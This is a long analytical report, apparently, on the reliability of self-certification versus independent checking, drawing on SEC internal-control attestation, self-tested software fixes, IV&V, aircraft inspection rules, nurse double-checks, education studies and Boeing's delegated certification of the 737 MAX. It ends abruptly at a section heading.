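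GAO's own evidence points slightly the other way but is too limited to settle anything. Its staff sampled 100 corrections to accounts from 2022 and 2023 and read what the companies said about their controls. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59%). A gap of that size could easily arise by chance in a sample of 100, and GAO warns against generalising from the sample. Every company in it had a known error in its accounts, so it also cannot show how often managers overlook weak controls.

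Early research supports attestation more strongly than later research does. In 2011, the SEC staff concluded that companies with attestation disclosed their faults more accurately and had to correct their accounts less often, and recommended no new exemptions. Auditors may since have become better at spotting weak controls during an ordinary audit of the accounts, which would shrink the difference attestation makes. The early results may also reflect differences between large and small companies rather than the effect of attestation.

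### What auditors miss

An auditor's opinion is also an unreliable standard for judging managers. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct unreliable accounts. Auditors had issued an adverse opinion on the controls of 34% of these companies, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. They had given the other 66% a favourable opinion and revised it only after the problem became public.

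The 66% figure, read as a false-clearance rate, overstates how often auditors miss bad controls. The study looks only at companies where something had gone wrong, and many of those are in the sample because the auditor missed the weakness. When an auditor spots a weakness early and the company repairs it, there may never be an error to correct, so that success does not appear in the sample. The study also covers no exempt companies, so it does not show whether managers on their own would have done better or worse.

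If auditors fail to report many weaknesses when they attest to a company's controls, a small gap between attested and exempt companies could mean that both groups' certificates are unreliable, rather than that managers need no outside check. Auditors may fail to report weaknesses because they depend on their clients' fees, a problem that affects outside checkers in many industries.

### The price of a second opinion

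Managers generally do not buy an attestation when they have the choice. Fewer than 6% of exempt companies obtained one in 2024, by the SEC's estimate, and the rate was never much above 7% between 2005 and 2011. The SEC infers that most of these managers think an attestation costs more than it is worth to them, but adds that they may ignore benefits to people outside the company. The low rate would also fit managers not wanting to find weaknesses in their controls, or not wanting investors to learn of them.

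GAO found that among 98 companies that lost their exemption from attestation between 2019 and 2023, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. The price of attestation is hard to separate from the rest of the bill because auditors do both jobs together and seldom itemise them. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the time auditors spent testing controls had risen from 3,000 hours in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the fees from about $900,000 to $3 million. Much of the cost is fixed, so it weighs most on small companies, which are also the most likely to have weaknesses in their controls.

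In May 2026 the SEC proposed a far wider exemption. Only companies with a float of at least $2 billion that had been reporting to the SEC for five years would still need an attestation. The SEC estimates that this would exempt 1,596 more companies, about 60% of those that now need one. It accepts that investors would probably lose some of the reliability that attestation brings, but argues that lower costs would encourage companies to join and stay on the stock market. It also expects the exemption to do less harm at these companies than at those already exempt, because the newly exempt ones are larger and more analysts follow them. At the end of October 2026 this was still a proposal.

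George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that many of these companies are not small. The five-year condition applies to companies of any size, and Georgiev (2026) calculated that the exemption would therefore cover GE Vernova, a power equipment maker with a float of $144 billion. General Electric spun it off too recently for it to have five years of reports. GE Vernova already has its controls audited every year.

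Auditors also have a stake in this argument. US accounting firms stand to lose more than $400 million in fees, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). Spread over 1,596 companies, that is about $250,000 each, close to GAO's figure for companies that become subject to attestation. Audit firms' evidence for attestation needs the same scrutiny as evidence from managers who want to be rid of it.

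### Declaring a weakness repaired

Remediation, the repair of a control, might mean hiring an accountant, changing who can approve a payment, or replacing the software. Managers then decide whether the repair has worked. At a company with attestation, the auditor tests the controls again before the next annual opinion, but investors in an exempt company usually have only the managers' word.

Exempt companies are slow to leave the list of those with ineffective controls, though they should leave it quickly if their managers were eager to declare repairs finished. The SEC found that 69% of the exempt companies that reported ineffective controls in 2024 had done so for four years running. The figure was 30% for middle-sized companies and 11% for the largest.

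The same tables give a rough estimate of how many companies declare their controls repaired in a given year. In 2023, 43.0% of exempt companies reported ineffective controls, and 33.2% reported them in both 2023 and 2024. So about a quarter of the exempt companies with a weakness in 2023 had a clean report a year later, compared with nearly half of the middle-sized companies and two-thirds of the largest. These fractions are approximate because companies join and leave the stock market and move between size groups.

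So most exempt managers with a known weakness keep admitting it year after year, which is some evidence that self-certifiers don't routinely announce repairs that haven't happened. One reason may be that the admission harms them less than it would a large company, since two in five of their peers are making the same one. Another may be that the common weaknesses of small companies, such as having too few accountants to divide up the work, are expensive to repair and hard to pass off as fixed.

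But persistence doesn't show whether managers who declared a repair were right. Testing that would require tracking each weakness after managers declared it fixed, and comparing how many came back with and without an auditor's confirmation. The SEC's figures record only whether a company had any material weakness at the end of each year. If a company reports a weakness in 2022, a repair in 2023 and the same weakness again in 2024, its repair has failed, but in these figures its trouble appears to have begun in 2024. A company that repairs its payment controls and then finds a fault in its tax accounts appears to have repaired nothing.

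The false certificates in Ge, Koester and McVay's study suggest a worse problem than claiming too early that a repair worked. The study's estimate of $719 million in lost performance comes from weaknesses that companies never reported and so, according to the study, never repaired. A manager who grades a material weakness as a lesser fault does not have to claim that a repair worked, because nobody outside the company knows a repair was needed.

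Investors seem to care about confirmed repairs. The SEC cites a 2009 study of companies that had disclosed faults in their controls and later received a clean opinion from the auditor. Around the time of that opinion, the return investors demanded on the companies' shares fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The SEC interprets this as a link between attestation and cheaper capital. However, investors may have been responding to the news that the controls now worked, and might also have responded if managers had announced it without an auditor's opinion. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with companies whose managers did that.

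A company can get such a confirmation before the annual audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the standards for US auditors, has a voluntary standard for this, AS 6115. Managers state in writing that a particular material weakness no longer exists and provide evidence. The auditor then tests the relevant controls and gives an opinion on that weakness only, not on the company's other controls. Since so few exempt companies voluntarily pay for an attestation, demand for this narrower check is probably low too, and a company that is unsure of its repair has the least reason to request one.

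## Engineers checking their own fixes

Managers who declare a financial control repaired gain something if investors believe them, but an engineer may fail to notice that a software repair doesn't work even with nothing to gain from saying it does. Every repair rests on an idea of what went wrong. If that idea is mistaken, the engineer will probably design the test around it too, and the faulty repair will pass.

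*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a flaw in the Linux operating system whose first repair was incomplete. Part of Linux read a number called *count* from the disk without checking whether it was too large. The first repair rejected any count above a maximum. But the program stored *count* in a format that allows negative numbers, and in that format a large enough value turns negative, which put it below the maximum and let it pass the new check. The complete repair, 18 days later, switched to a format without negative numbers.

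An engineer who thinks of a count as a positive number might test the first repair with 10 and 1,000, and it would handle both correctly. Only someone who already suspected the number format would try three billion, which the program would read as about minus 1.3 billion.

This blindness is different from the wish to be finished. More time or less pressure would help an engineer who wants to go home and may skip a test they know they should run, but it wouldn't help one who has the wrong idea of the fault and would run the same inadequate test anyway. Strictly speaking, blindness isn't self-certification bias, because it doesn't come from a stake in the verdict. But it still causes false clearances, and removing the stake will not prevent them. The two probably also reinforce each other, since someone in a hurry has less reason to question an idea that seems to work.

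### How often fixes fail

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were wrong and affected users.

The failure rate was highest, at 39%, for concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. These bugs often depend on split-second timing, so a clean test is weaker evidence that a fix worked. If a bug appears in one run out of 100, an engineer who changes nothing still has a 37% chance of seeing 100 clean runs.

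These fixes had already passed whatever checks the developers used, so the figures give the share of certified fixes that were faulty, which is not enough to determine how lenient the checks were. Suppose every sound fix passes and a fifth of the released fixes are faulty. That would happen if half of all attempted fixes were faulty and the checkers cleared a quarter of those, but also if only a fifth were faulty and the checkers cleared every one.

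Ignorance of the code also seems to cause bad fixes. Yin and colleagues report that the developers and reviewers of wrong fixes usually knew too little about the code involved, and that 27% of the wrong fixes came from developers who had never touched the files before. Those developers did worse than others only if they wrote less than 27% of all fixes. If they wrote 10%, for example, and a fifth of all fixes were wrong, then more than half of theirs were wrong.

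Other estimates are lower, partly because they count different things. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post, quotes the software researcher Capers Jones, who put the share of repairs that introduce a new defect at roughly 7%, and at over 20% in some very complex and badly structured programs. His figure leaves out repairs that only fail to fix the original fault.

Qi and colleagues studied 25,113 security flaws in open-source software that had linked patches (changes to the code) in the US National Vulnerability Database. Of these, 1,646 had more than one patch, and three researchers read through all 1,646. More than half had several patches only because a fix was applied to several versions or projects. But in 641 cases the first patch was incomplete, and in 119 a patch introduced a new bug. Since one flaw can belong to both groups, defective fixes affected between 2.6% and 3.0% of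 all 25,113 flaws.

That is almost certainly too low. In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that the database entry for a flaw links to the original patch but not to later corrections. The failed fixes they collected from Linux often led to a second entry for the correction. Qi's method would count such a failure as two flaws, each with one successful patch. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that 12% of security fixes are incomplete, and their definition of incomplete includes fixes that create new flaws.

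Failed repairs are common enough to matter even in mature software with many expert users. The exact rate depends on the kind of fault and on how hard people look for failures afterwards.

### What the first fix gets wrong

Liu's team studied 26 failed security fixes in Linux and identified three common reasons for failure, one of which was that developers mistook a symptom for the cause. In one case, a developer tried to stop a crash that occurred when the program used an empty memory address. The successful fix added a lock to keep parts of the program from interfering with each other. An engineer who tested the first fix only by checking for the original crash could easily have concluded that it worked.

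Other developers understood the fault but overlooked similar code elsewhere. One fix covered several Linux file systems but missed another with the same flaw. These developers were mistaken about where the fault occurred, and tests of only the repaired code would all pass without revealing the omission.

The remaining developers understood the fault but made a slip while repairing it. One meant to clear two pieces of memory but cleared the first one twice because of a spelling error, and nobody noticed for 1,564 days. A developer who understands the fault has a reasonable chance of catching this kind of slip on a second reading.

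Most of the failures came to light within 50 to 200 days. The team found its cases by searching 17 databases and bug trackers for words such as "incomplete" and "incorrect", so it could study only failures that someone had already recognised. It did not compare fixes tested by the engineers who wrote them with fixes tested by others. The cases make blindness a plausible cause of false clearance, but they cannot show how much of the failure rate it explains.

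Liu and colleagues then used software to search for unrepaired code that resembled code in earlier fixes. Among 1,615 Linux flaws, the search found two incomplete fixes that nobody had reported. A mechanical search has its own limits, but it doesn't depend on a developer's assumption about where to look. An AI system that writes both a patch and its tests could well have the same problem as a human developer, since one misreading of the fault would affect both.

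### Separate teams for checking software

In independent verification and validation (IV&V), people who did not build the software check it. The National Research Council distinguished technical, managerial and financial independence, which solve different parts of the problem. *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) quotes an engineering standard according to which technical independence helps to detect subtle errors that people too close to the solution overlook. Managerial and financial independence protect the checkers from pressure, but do not help if the checkers simply adopt the developers' mistaken account of the fault.

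In a NASA-funded experiment at Virginia Tech, two groups built software to the same requirements, but only one had an independent verification and validation (IV&V) team. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) reports that this group found faults earlier, took significantly less time to remove them and built a substantially more robust system. Arthur and Nance say that the effort of removing errors fell by half and that the group detected them a full phase earlier, which might mean catching a fault in the design before anyone has coded it.

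But the study had only one group on each side, so the result could have arisen because one group had better programmers. Counting many faults within each group makes the difference statistically significant but doesn't rule out that explanation. *A Study and Project-Based Evaluation of the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES)* (1997), which appears to describe the same exercise, calls it a quasi-experiment and a proof of concept for a more expensive true experiment. Arthur also helped to run the study and then co-wrote a paper whose subtitle calls checking without independence "a recipe for failure", so the most enthusiastic account of the results comes from someone with a position to defend.

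NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory got a different result when it tried IV&V on two medium-sized flight dynamics projects and compared them with two similar past projects. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports that the method neither helped the development process nor improved the product. Four projects are too few to settle much, and the older two may have differed in unmeasured ways. But the evidence in favor of IV&V is just as limited, so the two studies together don't establish how much a separate team adds on an ordinary project.

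The net cost of independent verification and validation (IV&V) depends on when the checkers start. Arthur and Nance cite one estimate that IV&V adds 10% to 18% to development costs, and another that catching faults early recovers 92% to 180% of that expense if the checkers start with the requirements, but only 20% to 28% if they start when coding begins. On a $10 million project with $1 million of IV&V, starting with the requirements would produce anything from a net loss of $80,000 to a net gain of $800,000, while starting at coding would lose $720,000 to $800,000. A check that begins after an engineer has finished a repair comes later still, so its main benefit would have to be preventing false clearances.

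### Required inspections in aircraft maintenance

US airlines may not let mechanics perform the required inspection of their own work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, each airline must list the jobs that need an inspection, including at least every job that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts. Inspectors must work under an inspection unit, and only that unit's supervisors, or a manager in charge of both inspection and maintenance, may overrule their decisions. The airline must also have procedures for reinspecting work after a mechanic has dealt with a problem that an inspector found.

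A mechanic who connects a control cable the wrong way round, believing it is correct, will see nothing wrong on a second look. The rule requiring a different person to inspect the work addresses this problem. It does less to counter the airline's interest in returning the aircraft to service, because the inspector and the mechanic may work for the same company and ultimately report to the same boss. Boeing employees who make certification findings for the regulator have a similar conflict.

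The rules for long flights by twin-engined aircraft also deal with repeated mistakes. A technician who misunderstands how to fit an oil seal and services both engines in one visit could cause both to fail on the same flight, although each is there partly as a backup for the other. Airlines therefore may not normally do the same work on paired critical systems in one visit. If they can't avoid it, they must use a different technician for each system or have a second qualified person supervise directly. Either way, they must then test the work.

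These rules show what regulators consider prudent but don't measure how many errors a second inspector catches. Hospitals provide more evidence on that.

### Second checks of medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. If each nurse misses one error in ten, and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only one in 100. If the second nurse always accepts what the first one says, they will still miss one in ten. If the second nurse checks properly half the time and otherwise agrees, they will miss 5.5 in 100.

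In practice, double-checks seem to fall well short of the ideal. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. If everything else was equal, the second nurse caught only about 29% of the errors that got past the first. The nurses may not have worked independently, or some errors may be hard for anyone to spot. The researchers doubted that such a small improvement mattered much to patients.

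*Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that saw no significant change in reported errors after it went from two checkers to one. Nurses reported four errors in seven months with single checks and five in the same months of the previous year. Counts that small could hide a large difference, and errors that nobody notices go unreported.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking. But it describes a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the comparative studies in that review had not defined independent checking or measured whether nurses practised it, so they may be weak evidence of what a properly independent check can do.

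*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, another review, describes routine checks that range from truly independent ones to "primed" confirmations, in which the second nurse already knows what answer to expect. Two signatures on a form do not show which kind took place. Nurses skip or shorten checks when they are interrupted, overloaded or short-staffed, and when they think the risk is low. A second checker can also diffuse responsibility, because each nurse relies on the other to be careful.

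A code reviewer who reads the fixer's explanation before looking at the fixer's passing tests is in much the same position as a primed nurse. The reviewer did not do the work and may have no stake in it, but starts from the fixer's explanation, which most needs questioning.

### Developers who evaluate their own teaching programmes

The closest parallel outside engineering is research on teaching programmes, where the people who build a programme often also measure whether it works. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, used studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government archive of education research. Within the same programme, studies that the developer had conducted or paid for found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did. If independent studies found that a programme raised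 an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 58th, a developer's study would show a rise to about the 63rd.

According to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, a 2019 draft covered 73 developer-commissioned studies and 96 independent ones, but only 18 programmes had both kinds. For those 18, the developer-commissioned studies reported results about 80% higher. The published article, *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*, concludes that better programmes do not explain the gap.

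Several other explanations remain. A developer may run the programme better than an ordinary school can, with well-trained teachers and close support, so pupils really do learn more. Developers may also leave disappointing studies unpublished, and Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that they do this more often than independent researchers. Wolf and colleagues also found that studies differed in which pupils they included. One developer's study dropped some pupils after they had been randomly assigned to the programme group. If those pupils were struggling, dropping them would make the programme look better than it was.

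Developers of school programmes often write their own tests, which is the closest parallel to an engineer testing their own repair. Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) found larger effects on tests written by people with a potential stake in the programme than on independent tests. Neither study quality nor how schools carried out the programmes explained the difference. The two kinds of test seemed to measure largely different things.

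Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, used pupils' answers to individual questions to study why effects are larger on tests that researchers write for their own studies. Across 54 results from 32 randomised trials, effects were 0.14 standard deviations larger on these tests than on independently developed ones. Programmes might, for example, raise scores greatly on a few questions that closely match the lessons and hardly at all on others. Allowing for such unevenness reduced the gap only to 0.12, so most of it remains unexplained.

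A higher score on the developer's own test can be accurate but still misleading. If a programme teaches 20 words and the test asks about those words, the score may accurately show that pupils learned them, but a school may be misled if it takes the score as evidence of better reading in general. Similarly, an engineer's test may show that a repair handles the cases the engineer had in mind, but users need it to handle the other cases too.

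### Knowledge and independence

The person who made a repair usually knows the most about it and doubts it the least. A stranger checking the repair would doubt it more but know less about it. Yin's results suggest that people who don't know the code are poor at repairing it and at reviewing other people's repairs, so a reviewer with no stake in a faulty fix may still approve it if they don't know the code.

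An invented example shows why it can help to have both the fixer and an outsider check a fix. Of 20 faulty fixes, 12 rest on a mistaken idea of the fault and 8 contain slips. The fixers catch 6 of the slips and none of the mistaken ideas, so they clear 14 faulty fixes. An outsider catches 8 of the mistaken ideas but only 3 of the slips, and so clears 9. If they check separately and either can block a release, only about 5 faulty fixes get through. Using both helps because they miss different things, so the advantage shrinks if the outsider copies the fixer's tests.

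The quickest way for an outsider to learn about a fault is to ask the engineer who fixed it, who will pass on any mistaken idea they have about it along with their knowledge. It would be safer to give the outsider the code and the original fault report first, and have them write down their own explanation and tests before they hear the fixer's. That takes longer, especially for someone new to the system. An engineer from another team who already knows similar code may be a reasonable compromise, though an employee of the same company still has some stake in the answer.

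## Employees who certify aircraft for their own employer

Many of the people who approve American airliners on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, work for the company that builds them. The FAA allows this under an arrangement called delegated certification. These employees often know the aircraft better than a government inspector would, and they need not have designed the part they are approving, but they depend on the manufacturer for their salaries.

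### Who may approve what

Congress gave the regulator power to delegate in the 1920s. Since 2005, companies have been able to apply for an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets them run a unit of employees who act for the FAA. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (2024), written by a panel that Congress ordered, describes how this works at Boeing. The company received its first authorizations in 2009, and its unit has more than 1,000 members. They approve designs, witness tests, inspect parts and issue certificates. A type certificate approves a design, while an airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft is safe to operate.

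While performing a task for the FAA, a member of the unit is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. But Boeing chooses the members and pays them, and their company supervisors influence their careers. Under the National Research Council's three-part test of independence, members can be technically independent, and partly managerially independent if Boeing's organisational structure allows it, but they are not financially independent.

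According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), the FAA once directly supervised the individual engineers it delegated to, but under the ODA programme it moved towards overseeing each company's system as a whole. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each member of an ODA unit and to assign its own advisers to them. The committee's staff interviewed Richard Kucera, a former GE Aviation engineer, who described having to check engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing the same engines to pass.

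The regulator relies on these employees partly because it has few staff of its own. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of 29 people mostly from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work.

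### What the FAA knew about MCAS

In March 2017, the FAA approved the 737 MAX, an updated version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its new engines changed how the aircraft handled, and in some conditions its nose tended to rise. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail.

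The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how MCAS took its readings from only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times, until the pilots lost control. The same sequence began on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

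Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and gave it more power over the stabilizer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not update its certification plans and some of its safety documents to describe these changes. The rest of the information was hard to piece together, because Boeing had revised the paperwork for an older 737 and described MCAS across several documents. The FAA received a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in the company's internal papers.

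The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, then handed them to Boeing's unit. An official who did not know how much MCAS had changed would have had little reason to object. Some FAA staff attended briefings on MCAS, so Boeing may have told the FAA more in person, but the review team could not find out what those briefings covered.

The FAA staff who decide how much training pilots need were also not fully aware of the MCAS software, because its description was removed from the draft pilot manual during certification. As a result, they could not judge what pilots should learn about it. According to the House committee, the FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail in January 2019, three months after the first crash.

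The US Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had nevertheless followed the established certification process. The inspector general blamed gaps in communication, and guidance that did not properly cover new technology in an existing aircraft model. An auditor who checked only whether everyone had completed the required steps could have approved the certification of MCAS.

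### Pressure, poor information and honest error

The best-known evidence of pressure is a survey Boeing carried out in November 2016, during the busiest period of the MAX's certification. More than 520 members of its unit took part, and 39% of those who answered believed they had experienced undue pressure. Four in five of that group had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving both Boeing and the FAA.

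The survey shows that the problem was not confined to a few people, but the House committee gives no response rate. If the unit was about as large in 2016 as in 2019, roughly a third of its members took part, and about 200 reported pressure. That would be 14% of the unit if nobody else felt pressure, but the true share could be well above 39% if people under pressure were afraid to answer. The survey also doesn't show how many people gave in to the pressure, or how many FAA engineers would have reported pressure from their own managers.

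The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on the unit's engineers, as had the FAA's oversight office. An engineer with a problem had to try to solve it inside Boeing's unit before involving the FAA's specialists. Engineers could contact the FAA directly with certain technical questions, but then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. A rule like this might discourage an engineer from raising a doubt even if nobody threatened them.

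Some of the mistakes probably would have happened without any pressure. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment, based on the FAA's own guidance, that a pilot who felt heavy forces on the controls would immediately adjust the stabilizer to relieve them. The crews of the two flights that crashed did not respond this way. An FAA engineer with no stake in the MAX might have accepted the same assumption, particularly because the agency had very few experts in how people interact with machines. Software engineers make a similar mistake when they misunderstand a fault and design the test around that misunderstanding.

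Other decisions are harder to classify. In June 2016 some Boeing engineers asked what would happen if a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and whether pilots would struggle if it activated repeatedly. According to the House committee, their colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or addressed them inadequately. They may have been thinking of the schedule or may have sincerely trusted pilots to cope. The day before the Lion Air crash, pilots on the same aircraft coped with the same fault, but only after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them which switches to use.

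Boeing also told the FAA in December 2018 that it had not repeated several tests after redesigning MCAS in 2016. Even if the original results were accurate, they described a weaker version of the software than the one on the aircraft. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it changed a model and relied on test results from before the change.

Poor information is the best documented of the three causes, because investigators could compare what Boeing knew with what its certification documents contained. It also made the other two worse, because specialists cannot correct an honest mistake in a document they have not seen or resist pressure to approve a change nobody has told them about.

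### What accident inquiries leave out

Accident inquiries have no comparison group, so they can mistake a common flaw for a cause. Suppose a manufacturer certifies 1,000 systems, half of them with scattered paperwork, and one system causes a crash. Even if scattered paperwork has no effect on safety, there is a 50% chance that investigators will find it in the records for that system. To know whether scattered paperwork is dangerous, they would need to know how common it is among systems that work.

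The Joint Authorities Technical Review also examined how the MAX's new electronically controlled spoilers and its ability to fly in icy conditions had been certified, and had no serious objection to either. So the same company and regulator could certify other parts of the same aircraft acceptably. But the review did not compare findings made by Boeing's unit with those made by the FAA, and the inquiries give no false-clearance rate for either.

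Engineers on any large project raise many concerns that come to nothing, so hindsight can make the questions engineers asked in June 2016 look like warnings. A fairer test of the colleagues' judgement would be to give reviewers a sample of concerns from the time, without saying which one preceded a crash, and ask them which deserved more work.

The review team believed that the FAA would probably have obtained a safer design if it had been more involved in certifying MCAS. That is plausible, but it is an opinion about something that did not happen. FAA staff can also be overruled. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the Senate Commerce Committee that a colleague had warned of uncontrolled fire from the 787's lithium-ion batteries, which had no fireproof enclosure. The FAA certified the aircraft without one. After battery fires, the FAA grounded the 787 and required a steel box of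 the kind its engineer had originally proposed.

The investigators had different interests. Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report, while the FAA set up the multinational review and supplied some of its members, though none who had worked on certifying the MAX. It is therefore more convincing that both, like the inspector general, found that the FAA understood little about MCAS. They had less basis for agreeing on how much delegation itself was to blame.

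### Separating the reviewers inside Boeing

After the crashes, Boeing tried to protect its unit. In 2021 it separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and the business divisions, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to hear members' concerns. The expert panel studied the results between March 2023 and February 2024. Its members conducted more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, and examined seven staff surveys and over 4,000 pages of company documents. They made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

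The FAA panel concluded that the restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation and had clearly communicated the unit's independence to employees. But retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and through furlough ranking, which affects who loses work first when the company cuts back. The panel said this influenced members' ability to do their FAA work effectively.

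This is probably the most useful finding on how to separate reviewers inside a firm, because the company had already tried to do so. A new reporting line can stop a design manager from ordering a reviewer to approve something. It does much less for a reviewer who expects to return to ordinary engineering work, or whose pay depends on managers outside the unit. Such a reviewer can feel pressure without being threatened, because they know who will decide their next pay rise.

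The FAA requires Boeing to check how well each engineering member of its unit performs the delegated work. Boeing involved the member's company supervisor in this assessment, which is part of its annual audit of the unit, although the supervisor had authority over the member's pay and career. The panel warned that this could erode the member's independence, and recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider removing people outside the unit from the audit.

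The new structure was also only partly in place. Some engineers said they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and the written procedures still described the old organisation. Others said their assignments were changed without their asking, or their managers treated them differently, after someone had raised a concern about interference. When the panel asked for measures of whether the reforms were working, Boeing provided none.

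Separation also made some employees hesitant to discuss compliance with members of the unit, because a heated conversation could look like interference. This hesitation weakens a benefit of delegation, which is supposed to give the reviewer easy access to people who know the design. The panel recommended making clear that reviewers could still mentor colleagues and help them learn to demonstrate compliance.

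Even if Boeing's reviewers had been better protected from company pressure, FAA managers could still have overruled them. FAA employees described cases in which their own managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's specialists and the company's reviewers, without consulting them.

The panel's evidence has limits. Boeing and two unions had run the surveys, which the panel analysed mainly for respondents' opinions. It did not count cases of retaliation, so its findings show how retaliation could happen but not how common it was. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more cautious. Some panel members were also close to the subject. One managed the FAA office that dealt with Boeing's certification, and another, Javier de Luis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had lost his sister in one of the crashes.

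At a Senate hearing on the findings, de Luis said that employees had a very real fear of retribution if they held their ground (Cantwell, 2024, *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*). The FAA later agreed with all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both (FAA, 2024, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*). Its agreement does not show that the recommendations will work, but the FAA had no obvious reason to accept criticism of itself that it thought was wrong.

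### A separate authority at NASA

Investigators found a similar problem at NASA after the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry in February 2003, killing its seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but mission managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reported that the shuttle's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their resources, so cost and schedule pressure could influence safety decisions without anyone intending it.

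The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. This goes further than Boeing's restructuring, because a shuttle manager could neither grant an exception nor cut the budget of the people who refused one. The authority's engineers would still work for NASA, so they would share its general interest in keeping the shuttle flying.

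The shuttle's later record cannot show whether such separation works. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 missions and none in the remaining 22. If the risk had stayed the same, there would have been a 68% chance of 22 safe missions in a row. NASA also changed the fuel tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so a much longer safe run would not have shown how much the organisational reforms contributed.

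### Approvals returned to Boeing

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 after problems with production quality. It let Boeing issue certificates for some of these aircraft again from 29 September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). It returned the job to Boeing for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, after seeing "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own over the previous eight months (FAA, 2026).

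Alternating weeks are a good basis for comparison because Boeing and the FAA were certifying the same models from the same production system. But the FAA's announcement does not give figures or identify who made the findings. Similar numbers of findings would suggest that Boeing was about as strict as the FAA if each reported the faults it found in its own weeks. If FAA inspectors made the findings throughout, they would show only that the aircraft were equally good.

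Even with figures, serious faults may have been too rare to compare Boeing with the FAA reliably. Suppose each side certified 200 aircraft, four of which had a serious fault, and the FAA found all four while Boeing found two. Chance could easily explain that difference, even though Boeing would have missed half the faults. Boeing also knew which weeks it was responsible for certification and that the FAA was watching, so the trial may not predict how strict Boeing will be after several years of routine work.

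The decision returns the authority to approve individual aircraft, but not the design of the 737 MAX or 787, as the trade magazine Airways points out. Checking that an aircraft matches an approved design leaves less room for judgement than deciding whether new software is safe, and MCAS was a failure of design approval. Eight good months on the production line are therefore weak evidence about how Boeing's employees would judge another system like MCAS.

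The FAA has become more involved in design approval. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' responses when it certified the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, in August 2026. But a manufacturer can still influence a regulator's own tests. A separate investigation by Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests while the repaired MAX was awaiting recertification. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which had been one of Boeing's main misjudgments the first time.

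### The case for delegation

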